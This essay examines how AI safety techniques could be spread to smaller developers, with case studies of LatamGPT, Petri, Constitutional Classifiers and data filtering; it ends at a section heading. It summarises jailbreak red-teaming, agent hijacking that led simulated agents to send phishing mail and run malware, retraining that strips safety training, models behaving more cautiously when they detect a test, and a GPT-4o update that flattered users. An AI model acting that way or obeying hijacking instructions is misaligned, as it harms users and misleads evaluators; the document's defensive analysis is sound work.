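# Spreading AI Safety Techniques to Less-Resourced Developers: Lessons from Climate Technology Transfer

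## What would be transferred, and to whom?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have techniques for finding out whether a model is dangerous, blocking harmful uses, and training a model to behave well. A few leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of this work because they have the money, computing power and specialist staff. Many other organisations train or adapt models with far less of all three. An open question in AI governance is whether an international institution could spread the leading laboratories' safety techniques to these organisations, roughly as UN bodies have tried to spread clean technology to poorer countries.

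Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, led the development of LatamGPT, a language model for Spanish, Portuguese and English. Its developers started with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had already trained and released, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text covering 20 countries. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) lists the release date as 29 May 2026. The project cost $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank and CENIA's own funds, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, though the comparison somewhat favours LatamGPT because Meta had already paid for the expensive part of the training.

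LatamGPT's model card, the document that accompanies the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains no safety test results. The team promises a technical report with its evaluation methods, so tests may well exist. In the meantime, the team recommends that anyone who builds LatamGPT into a product evaluate it for that use, add filters where appropriate and watch for misuse, and it makes those users responsible for doing so. A ministry or hospital that adopts the model would therefore have to find the tests and filters itself.

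The stakes in this case are modest, and the likely harms are things like bad medical advice. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an independent test, found that LatamGPT scores below the Llama model it is built on in every general benchmark but one. Its advantage is its knowledge of the region. Other developers outside the leading group release models with much more dangerous abilities, and they lack different things.

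### Three kinds of safety technique

"Safety technique" here covers evaluations, safeguards and alignment methods. A language-model homework helper for schoolchildren can illustrate all three.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The makers of the homework helper might send it several hundred messages of the kind a distressed teenager would write, and count the dangerous replies. The test informs the makers about the model without changing it.

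A safeguard stops or limits harmful use. For example, a small second program could check every message to the homework helper and block requests for instructions on making explosives. An alignment method trains the model itself to behave as its developers intend. In one such method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers then train the model further to give the kind of answer people preferred.

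Whether a safety technique is built into a model or runs outside it matters a great deal once a developer gives the model away. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output, anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such models are not fully open source, because the developers keep back the training data and training code. People who download the weights get whatever alignment training went into them, and can undo it with some further training. They do not get the filter that ran on the developer's own servers. The developer also cannot take the model back. The company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

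### Who would receive them

A less-resourced developer is an organisation that trains or adapts models with far less computing power, money or safety staff than the leading laboratories. The term includes developers in rich countries, such as a five-person start-up in Toronto. Recipients fall into three groups, and help designed for one would be of little use to another.

The strongest less-resourced developers are the open-weight laboratories, which trail the frontier by months. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. In cyber capability, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese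 company Z.ai, which was six to seven months behind. That lag is little comfort, because Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

These laboratories already know what an evaluation is. Z.ai staff helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, cut hacking material from the data for that model before releasing the weights. The model is in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so "less-resourced" is a relative term. Such firms could use help with frontier research. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list the priorities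 for open-weight models: testing what a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, filtering the training data, making a model reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities, and tracing harmful versions in circulation. Rival companies probably have some of the relevant know-how, and they have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

Builders of national and regional-language models, such as the LatamGPT team, have a more basic problem: many of the tests and filters they would borrow are in the wrong language. *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose developers are also outside the leading laboratories, reports a serious set of safety tests. Each model answered 88 sets of chat tasks, with 16,458 scored answers, and the largest effort went into 311 further tasks for models acting as agents. But all 88 sets of chat tasks were in English. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English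 and grant it in another language, or miss a slur that local readers would catch. For this reason, the project behind the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, collected attacks on models across African languages, covering harms from unsafe medical advice to extremism.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a safeguard model built for Southeast Asia that covers eight languages and leads on a benchmark of cultural safety. Its developers left out other languages of the region because no benchmark existed for them, so they could not test the model in those languages. Some of the help this group needs is therefore new work that a laboratory in San Francisco cannot simply hand over. It requires native speakers to write test questions and people who know what counts as harmful in a given place.

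The largest group is probably the adapters, teams that take someone else's model and fit it to a task. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes UlizaMama, a system in Kenya that is built on a Llama 3 model and answers more than 12,000 questions a day about maternal health. Its developers added an automated auditor that continually checks the quality of the replies. Many small teams could not manage that, but adapters need something like it because fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a model to a task, can weaken the original developer's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Tse and colleagues stress this risk and add that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything built on it. An adapter may have no safety staff, so it needs tests it can afford to rerun after each round of fine-tuning, a ready-made filter, and prompt notice from the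 original developer when a fault is found in the base model.

The groups overlap. LatamGPT is a regional-language model and also an adaptation of Llama, and its builders could use both sorts of help.

### What moving a technique involves

Technology transfer is the movement of equipment, knowledge and skills from those who have a technology to those who do not, until the recipients can use it themselves. ecbi's *Pocket Guide to Technology under the UNFCCC* (2020), written for climate negotiators, divides technology into "hardware" (physical tools), "software" (the knowledge and skills to use them) and "orgware" (the institutions and rules around them). It also cites the view of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that selling or leasing goods is not enough. The recipient must be able to install, operate and maintain the equipment, and to choose and adapt technologies for local conditions.

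For AI safety, the equipment is computing power, test software and filter models. The knowledge is in papers and manuals, and the skills are in people. The institutional part might be as simple as a rule about who can delay a release when a test goes badly. UNCTAD also describes stages of industrial development, from buying machinery, through learning by imitation, to doing one's own research. These stages fit AI only loosely, but many adapters are at the buying stage, while Z.ai is clearly doing its own research. A programme that treated them alike would be too basic for Z.ai or too advanced for those adapters.

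Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together rather than from documents. In the *K2-Horizon* tests, for example, another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded every final chat answer. Any competent programmer could copy that arrangement from the written description, but learning to recognize when the grader is wrong, or when a model has passed by misunderstanding the question, takes reading a great many transcripts, ideally next to someone who has done it before. The African benchmark used several AI judges and a 20-point scoring guide, and included only attacks that worked repeatedly. A newcomer can easily read about those precautions but will find it harder to judge which of them a new test needs.

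Absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to understand, adapt and use knowledge from outside. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats it as something outsiders can help build through education, infrastructure and support for local businesses. Basic shortages can limit it. Loading LatamGPT takes about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a team needs several expensive chips before it can run any tests. A team short of money might choose the smallest filter available, but SEA-Guard's developers warn against this because they found that a filter model with half a billion parameters can fail to flag anything as harmful. If the team had no way to test its filter, it would see no alarms and might not realize the filter was failing.

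Another obstacle is dual use, meaning that some techniques can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a test of whether a model can break into computers contains exercises in breaking into computers. Ho and colleagues expected dual use to hamper any body that tried to distribute AI widely. The problem is narrower for safety techniques than for whole models, but it is most serious for evaluations of dangerous abilities, which the open-weight laboratories have most reason to want.

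### Why the market may supply too little

Suppose Z.ai spends heavily to make its next model useless to criminals. Hospitals, banks and browser users all over the world would benefit, and most of them will never pay Z.ai anything. The company itself would use up staff time, release the model later and perhaps end up with a weaker product.

Economists call this sort of benefit a public good. It is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be shut out. A stable climate is the standard example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI and reaches the usual conclusion that markets may provide too little safety. The reason is the free-rider problem, in which each company or country can benefit from the others' efforts without making its own. The *International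 AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create.

The protection that safety techniques provide is a public good, but the means of producing it often are not. A published test suite is close to a public good, since a thousand teams can use it at once. An unpublished one is a club good, which members can share freely but outsiders cannot use. An engineer's time is a private good, because an afternoon spent with a team in Nairobi cannot also be spent with one in Jakarta. Publishing more would therefore spread documents and code but leave engineers' tacit knowledge about as scarce as before, and that scarcity is a large part of the case for an institution with a budget.

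The shortfall may be smaller than the theory implies. Companies fear lawsuits and bad press, and their customers want reliable products. Blomquist and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful state may provide a public good for its own benefit, whatever others do. Leading laboratories also have a selfish motive to help, because a criminal will pick the least protected model that is capable enough, which leaves careful companies exposed to careless ones. The Singapore Consensus holds that sharing much of what safety research finds is often in the common interest and brings little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

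But Bengio and colleagues write in the same document that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. This supports the case for spreading techniques, since the techniques evidently exist, but it also suggests that some developers could have used them and did not. Supplying techniques may therefore not be enough, and Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. Free help does most for developers that are willing to use safety techniques but unable to do so on their own. Much of the value of a transfer scheme depends on how many developers fit that description, which is an empirical question.

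Climate policy is the usual comparison because governments faced a similar problem there and made formal promises about it. In the 1992 UN climate convention, developed countries pledged to "take all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance" the transfer of clean technology to developing countries, and in 2010 the parties set up bodies to deliver it, including the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), as ecbi recounts. Those promises were made between countries, but the recipients of AI safety techniques would mostly be companies, universities and small teams. Some would be in rich countries, and some would compete directly with the donors.

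## What does it take to adopt each technique?

What it takes to adopt a safety technique depends on whether the developer trains its own model from scratch, and on whether it runs the model on its own servers or releases the weights. A laboratory that trains its own models, such as Z.ai, can control what they learn from the start. A team that adapts Llama can't control what the original model learned, but it can test the adapted version and, if it runs the service itself, add a filter and monitor how people use the model.

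### Evaluation software and test sets

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free toolkit for running tests on AI models. A developer loads a set of questions or tasks, and the software sends each one to the model, provides tools such as a web browser if the test needs them, grades the answers and keeps a log for staff to read. It grades multiple-choice answers by matching them to the correct option, and it can use a second model to grade free text. The institute says Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model.

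Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines test sets with red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weak points. Its intended users include compliance teams as well as developers, according to the OECD's *Project Moonshot* entry. A team that builds on a commercial model needs only an API key, the password that lets its software call the model over the internet. A team with its own model has to write a short connector, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

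Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests a model's behaviour over whole conversations. A person writes a short description of a scenario, such as an assistant that comes across evidence of fraud at work. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis this way with minutes of hands-on effort. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a comparison in which each model faced 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts. Three judges scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model.

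A donor can hand over nearly all of this as code and text. The recipient needs at least one person who can program, either some computing power or a budget for calls to the auditor and judge models, and the tacit knowledge to tell a good test from a bad one.

Petri's history shows how scores can mislead. Many capable models can recognise that they are in a test and behave more cautiously, so the results look better than they should. To reduce this effect, Anthropic's staff rewrote scenarios by hand and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took less unprompted action than before. After reading the transcripts, staff concluded that the temptations had probably become so subtle that some models missed them. A newcomer who looked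 only at the scores could easily have mistaken the drop in unprompted action for an improvement in safety.

The UK AI Security Institute evidently saw the same gap between having tools and knowing how to use them. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a written guide to the methods its staff had developed while testing frontier models. Written guides help, but personal contact seems to matter too. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company, which specialises in testing, replaced its own software with the institute's Inspect. One reason was that Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features by the next morning. A well-known evaluator in the same small field can expect that kind of attention, but it is less clear that the two hundredth team to ask would get it.

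Recipients that don't work in English must also adapt the tests to their own language. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026), the library of ready-made tests, lists English as its language. A team working in Swahili would need its own questions and would have to check that the judge model grades Swahili answers sensibly.

An evaluation protects people only if someone delays a release or fixes a fault because of it. Developers have to test an open-weight model before publishing it, and the test should cover what the model can do after someone has retrained it. This need not take much computing for a small model. In the filtering study described below, retraining attacks on models with 6.9 billion parameters took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

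### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Most filters of this kind are classifiers, smaller language models that sort users' messages and the main model's replies into acceptable and unacceptable. The easiest one to adopt is probably OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language. The classifier takes the policy and a message as input, reasons about whether the message breaks the policy, and returns a label. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. There are two versions, both open-weight and under a permissive licence, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

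The smaller version has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page. TechInformed reports that it fits on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. Almost any company that runs a model at all could meet that requirement. Donors can also supply the policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of rules for products that teenagers use, written so that developers can paste them in. The makers of a homework helper could start with those rules and adjust them.

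How well the tool works is harder to judge. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal multi-policy benchmark, against 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger model. Those scores are a poor guide to how often either model would err on one simple rule. The article also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. OpenAI recommends the tool when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier, when the harm is hard to define, and when speed matters less than a well-explained label. Less-resourced developers will often lack examples, but they may care a lot about speed, because reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. Maginative reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to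 safety reasoning in some launches.

Anthropic used a different method for the most dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of what the system should allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what it should block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model without safety training write large numbers of questions and answers of both kinds. They added variations by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as known kinds of attack, then trained small models on the result. One classifier reads the user's message and another scores the reply as it is generated, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

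Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype protected by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on most forbidden questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype refused too many innocent requests to be usable, so the team built a milder version and ran automated tests on it. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic acknowledges that a later public contest turned up one universal jailbreak.

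The extra computing has since fallen to roughly 1%, by Anthropic's estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the constant use of a compute-heavy classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak.

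This system is more effective but harder to pass on. A probe works only on the model whose internal activity it was trained to read, so every recipient needs a new one. A team that runs an open-weight model can see that activity, but a team that rents a commercial model through an API usually cannot. The recipient also needs the training examples, which donors will hesitate to share. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details to protect their system, and a laboratory cannot post a collection of detailed answers to questions about chemical weapons on a website. Donors can freely share the method, the harmless half of the examples and perhaps a finished classifier.

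All of this assumes that the developer runs the service. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially disable a filter released alongside an open-weight model. The filter is still worth including, because users such as hospitals have no wish to disable it. Tse and colleagues note that it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated misuse and gives honest companies a starting point for their own protection.

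### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Developers can remove documents containing dangerous information before training, so that the model never learns it and cannot easily reproduce it. Of the techniques, this one seems the most likely to remain effective after a model's weights are published.

The main public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to produce a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms after checking. They then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained too few to be of concern. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier decided which of the remaining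 documents to remove. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all of them.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying what the filter removed. On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted biology, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35% (guessing would give 25%). On a version that kept the models from comparing the options, strict filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, about chance. Average scores on general knowledge fell by only half a percentage point.

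The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, over 10,000 training steps, but the models remained resistant to relearning it. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for adapters, who routinely retrain models with no harmful intent.

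But filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave one a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A model with a search engine may therefore need other protection. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with access to such passages. Filtering also seems to work for limiting knowledge but not for preventing toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse, and suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to be good at virology but doesn't need them to produce toxic text.

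Later work gives reason for caution about how long the protection lasts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. With filtering alone, their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting such text. When they also interrupted the main training at intervals to push the model away from medicine, it needed about 2.1 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the results are compatible because predicting medical prose is a different task from answering specialist questions, and the models were smaller. Quoting a single figure for how long filtering lasts would therefore be misleading.

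How well data filtering works may depend on the model's size and how carefully developers filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering suppresses unwanted knowledge more strongly in larger language models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. However, Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective. They also list offensive hacking as an open problem because it overlaps so closely with defensive security. Most frontier laboratories still do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Moonshot AI, which is outside the leading group, also removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

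O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most thorough filter added 0.83% to the computing operations in a training run. People usually cite this figure, but it may understate the computing resources a developer needs. Training one model took about 15,632 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip). The filtering run occupied a cluster of 80 chips for about a day and a half. If the team had to pay for the whole cluster throughout, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the training run. Much of the filtering was presumably text searching, which leaves the chips idle, so a careful engineer could reduce the GPU-hours. A developer also needs to filter each dataset only once, and filtering takes less computing relative to training as models get larger.

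The researchers released their code, their models and the unfiltered data, but withheld the collection of documents they had removed. A recipient could reuse the method for biology in English quite quickly. For another hazard, it would need its own expert-labelled examples, which are expensive. The biology examples came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. For another language, it would need new terms and a classifier that works in that language. Casper and colleagues cite the many languages of internet text as one reason filtering is difficult at scale. A team may also not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

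The greatest limitation of filtering is that few developers can use it. It has to happen before the model learns from the data, so it is open to laboratories that train from scratch and hardly anyone else. The LatamGPT team could filter the 297 billion tokens it added, but not what Llama had already learned from Meta's data. For developers who adapt existing models, the realistic way to benefit is to choose a base model whose developer filtered its training data.

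### Training on preferences or written principles

Most chatbots behave well because of alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT. First, people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the main model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the main model towards higher scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the rankings, which is simpler for a small team.

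Training on written principles replaces many of the human comparisons. In the version Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written rule, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same rules, which replaces human comparisons on questions of harm. The list of rules may be only a few pages long, so it is easy to translate and debate.

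In the InstructGPT experiment, about 40 contractors supplied the examples and rankings. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The effect on harm was more modest. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the trained models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Alignment training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 itself. That figure excludes the contractors' time, which is likely to be the larger burden for a small developer.

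A donor can hand over the training code, written principles and comparisons between answers. The recipient needs several powerful chips for hours or days, depending on the size of its model, and someone who has done this before, because a badly tuned run can easily produce a model that refuses too much or flatters its users. Above all, it needs comparisons collected in its users' languages. An American contractor's preference for a frank answer about contraception might not suit a clinic in rural Pakistan, and a translated dataset would carry over that preference unnoticed. For most regional-language developers, paying local people to compare answers is probably the most useful step.

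Alignment training stays in a model after release, but Tse and colleagues report that training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo it. They also report that some methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge fail after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering complements alignment training because it limits what a model knows rather than shaping how it behaves, and neither is a good substitute for the other.

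### Monitoring deployed models

Monitoring takes place after live filtering. The developer records how people use the model, runs software over the record to flag suspicious or faulty exchanges, and has a person review them. The reviewer may then close an account, correct the filter, report a crime or withdraw the model. Some misuse shows up only at this stage, as a pattern across many messages that each look innocent. Developers of closed models can also ask customers who they are before granting access.

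It is hard to measure how much harm this prevents, since a company that closes an account seldom learns what the customer would have done next. The best evidence comes from individual cases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over three million times a month and that OpenAI could not withdraw.

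A donor can easily share the monitoring software, which is ordinary, and written procedures for handling an alarm. The recipient has to supply storage, a legal basis for keeping private conversations, and people who read the users' language and can recognize signs of trouble. How much they have to read depends on the quality of the filter. A service that handles 12,000 exchanges a day, roughly as many as UlizaMama, would have six flagged exchanges to read each day at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. A cruder filter that flags 1% would produce 120, and a tired reviewer would soon start to approve them without checking them properly.

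Monitoring a model requires running the service. When a developer publishes the weights, the ability to monitor passes to whoever hosts the model, so Tse and colleagues look to hosting platforms to check identities and monitor usage. No one can monitor a person who runs the model on a private computer. Tse and colleagues also describe ways to mark a model's weights so that investigators can recognise a modified copy, although a determined person can defeat these methods. A developer that is unsure about a model can keep it on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security companies access, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

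### What a 20-person developer would pay

A hypothetical company of 20 people adapts an open-weight model into a health assistant in a regional language. It runs the service itself, answers 12,000 questions a day and releases a new version every two months. It already pays for the chips that run the model and checks whether the answers are useful. The incremental cost of a basic safety programme is what the company would spend on top of that.

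The numbers of transcripts and scores below follow Anthropic's comparison with Petri. The other quantities and all the prices and wages are assumed round numbers, with money in US dollars. Anyone planning a real budget would need to replace them.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---:|
| **Computing** | | |
| Behaviour tests with Petri | Six releases, each with 362 transcripts at $2 and 1,086 scores at $0.25 | $5,973 |
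| Standard test sets with Inspect | Six releases, 50 GPU-hours each at $3 | $900 |
| Additional alignment training | Six releases, 100 GPU-hours each at $3 | $1,800 |
| Filter on every exchange | Two small graphics chips running all year at $1 an hour each | $17,520 |
| Storage of logs | $100 a month | $1,200 |
| *Computing subtotal* | | *$27,393* |
| **Salaries** | | |
| Safety engineer | One person, full time, including taxes and benefits | $120,000 |
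| Review of flagged exchanges | 1% of traffic, two minutes each, at $25 an hour | $36,500 |
| Test questions and comparisons in the local language | 1,800 items, ten minutes each, at $25 an hour | $7,500 |
| *Salaries subtotal* | | *$164,000* |
| **Total** | | **$191,393** |

Salaries make up 86% of the programme's total cost, so free computing would cover only about a seventh of it. If all 20 employees cost as much as the safety engineer, the programme would add about 8% to the payroll.

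The prices are guesses, but the proportions are fairly robust. With wages at half the assumed level, the total falls to about $109,000 and computing rises to a quarter of it. The price of a Petri transcript is the least certain, because it depends on which models act as auditor and judge. If the Petri tests cost ten times as much, computing would come to about $81,000, still only half the cost of salaries. A better filter would save more than cheaper computing. If the company reached Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the cost of reviewing flagged exchanges would fall from $36,500 to about $1,800.

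The budget leaves out legal advice, managers' time and the cost of delaying a release, and one engineer cannot cover nights and holidays. It also leaves out data filtering, which this company cannot use. If the company trained its own model on the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, the training run would cost about $47,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. Filtering would add up to $8,600, excluding the cost of having experts label documents.

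### Ranking the techniques

The ranking below is a judgement about adapters that run their own service, probably the largest group of recipients. It runs from techniques a team could have working within days to techniques most such teams could not use at all. For a laboratory that trains from scratch, data filtering would move up to third, because its engineers already handle training data and the method is public. A developer that publishes its weights and runs no service could not use monitoring, and could offer a filter only as an optional extra.

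| Rank | Technique | What a donor can hand over | What the recipient must supply | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation software and test sets | Code, test questions, scenarios, written guides | A programmer, modest computing, local-language questions, skill in reading results | Still useful, but the developer must test before release and include retrained versions |
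| 2 | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Weights, policies, training recipes | A small graphics chip for the simplest kind, local examples to check it, a new probe for each model | Users can switch them off; they still help honest users |
| 3 | Training on preferences or principles | Code, comparisons, written principles | Powerful chips for a short time, an experienced engineer, local people to compare answers | Stays in the model, but a little retraining can remove it |
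| 4 | Monitoring | Software, written procedures | Staff every day of the year, knowledge of local harms, permission to keep records | Passes to whoever hosts the model; impossible on private computers |
| 5 | Filtering of training data | Code, lists of terms, small classifiers, filtered models | A full training run, expert-labelled examples for each hazard and language | The most durable of the five, though a model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it |

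## Do smaller developers lag on safety, and why?

Models from outside the leading laboratories do worse on most published safety tests. The evidence is best for the Chinese open-weight laboratories, because government institutes have tested their models, and thin for small teams that adapt someone else's model. The causes of the gap are harder to establish, but they matter because technology transfer would help developers that lack techniques, money or staff, and would do little for those that could already protect their models but have no strong reason to.

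### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on their own, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. The DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to follow them than the American agents. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

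CAISI has a stake in the result, since part of its job is to promote American leadership in AI, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But bias could hardly produce a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. Publishing the weights probably doesn't explain the whole difference either, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight.

Results for a newer Chinese model were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models. But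 it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

A joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same weakness in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks in UK AISI's own tests, but the testers simply asked again a few times.

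These comparisons don't separate a developer's size from its country or its decision to publish the weights. CAISI tested American models with the safeguards the public encounters, including any filters on the company's servers. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own machines, so it would have missed any filter on Z.ai's own service. The test is therefore a better measure of what a criminal can get from the model than of how carefully Z.ai runs that service. It still understates the misuse risk, because CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove it.

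The pattern also appears outside government tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

### What companies publish

Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, a gap CAISI noted in each part of its assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Z.ai skipped the safety tests or ran them and kept the results private.

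The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has experts grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. In the December edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also received a D, although they have ample computing power.

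The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but doesn't publish the results will do badly. But withholding results is still a problem, because a hospital that wants to adapt GLM-5.2 can't learn from unpublished tests.

A company's wealth does not seem to explain how much it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led team, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for their disclosures about data, computing and use as well as safety. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI tied for last place with a score of 14. IBM may disclose more because it sells mainly to businesses that have to satisfy auditors and regulators.

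### Weaker protection outside English

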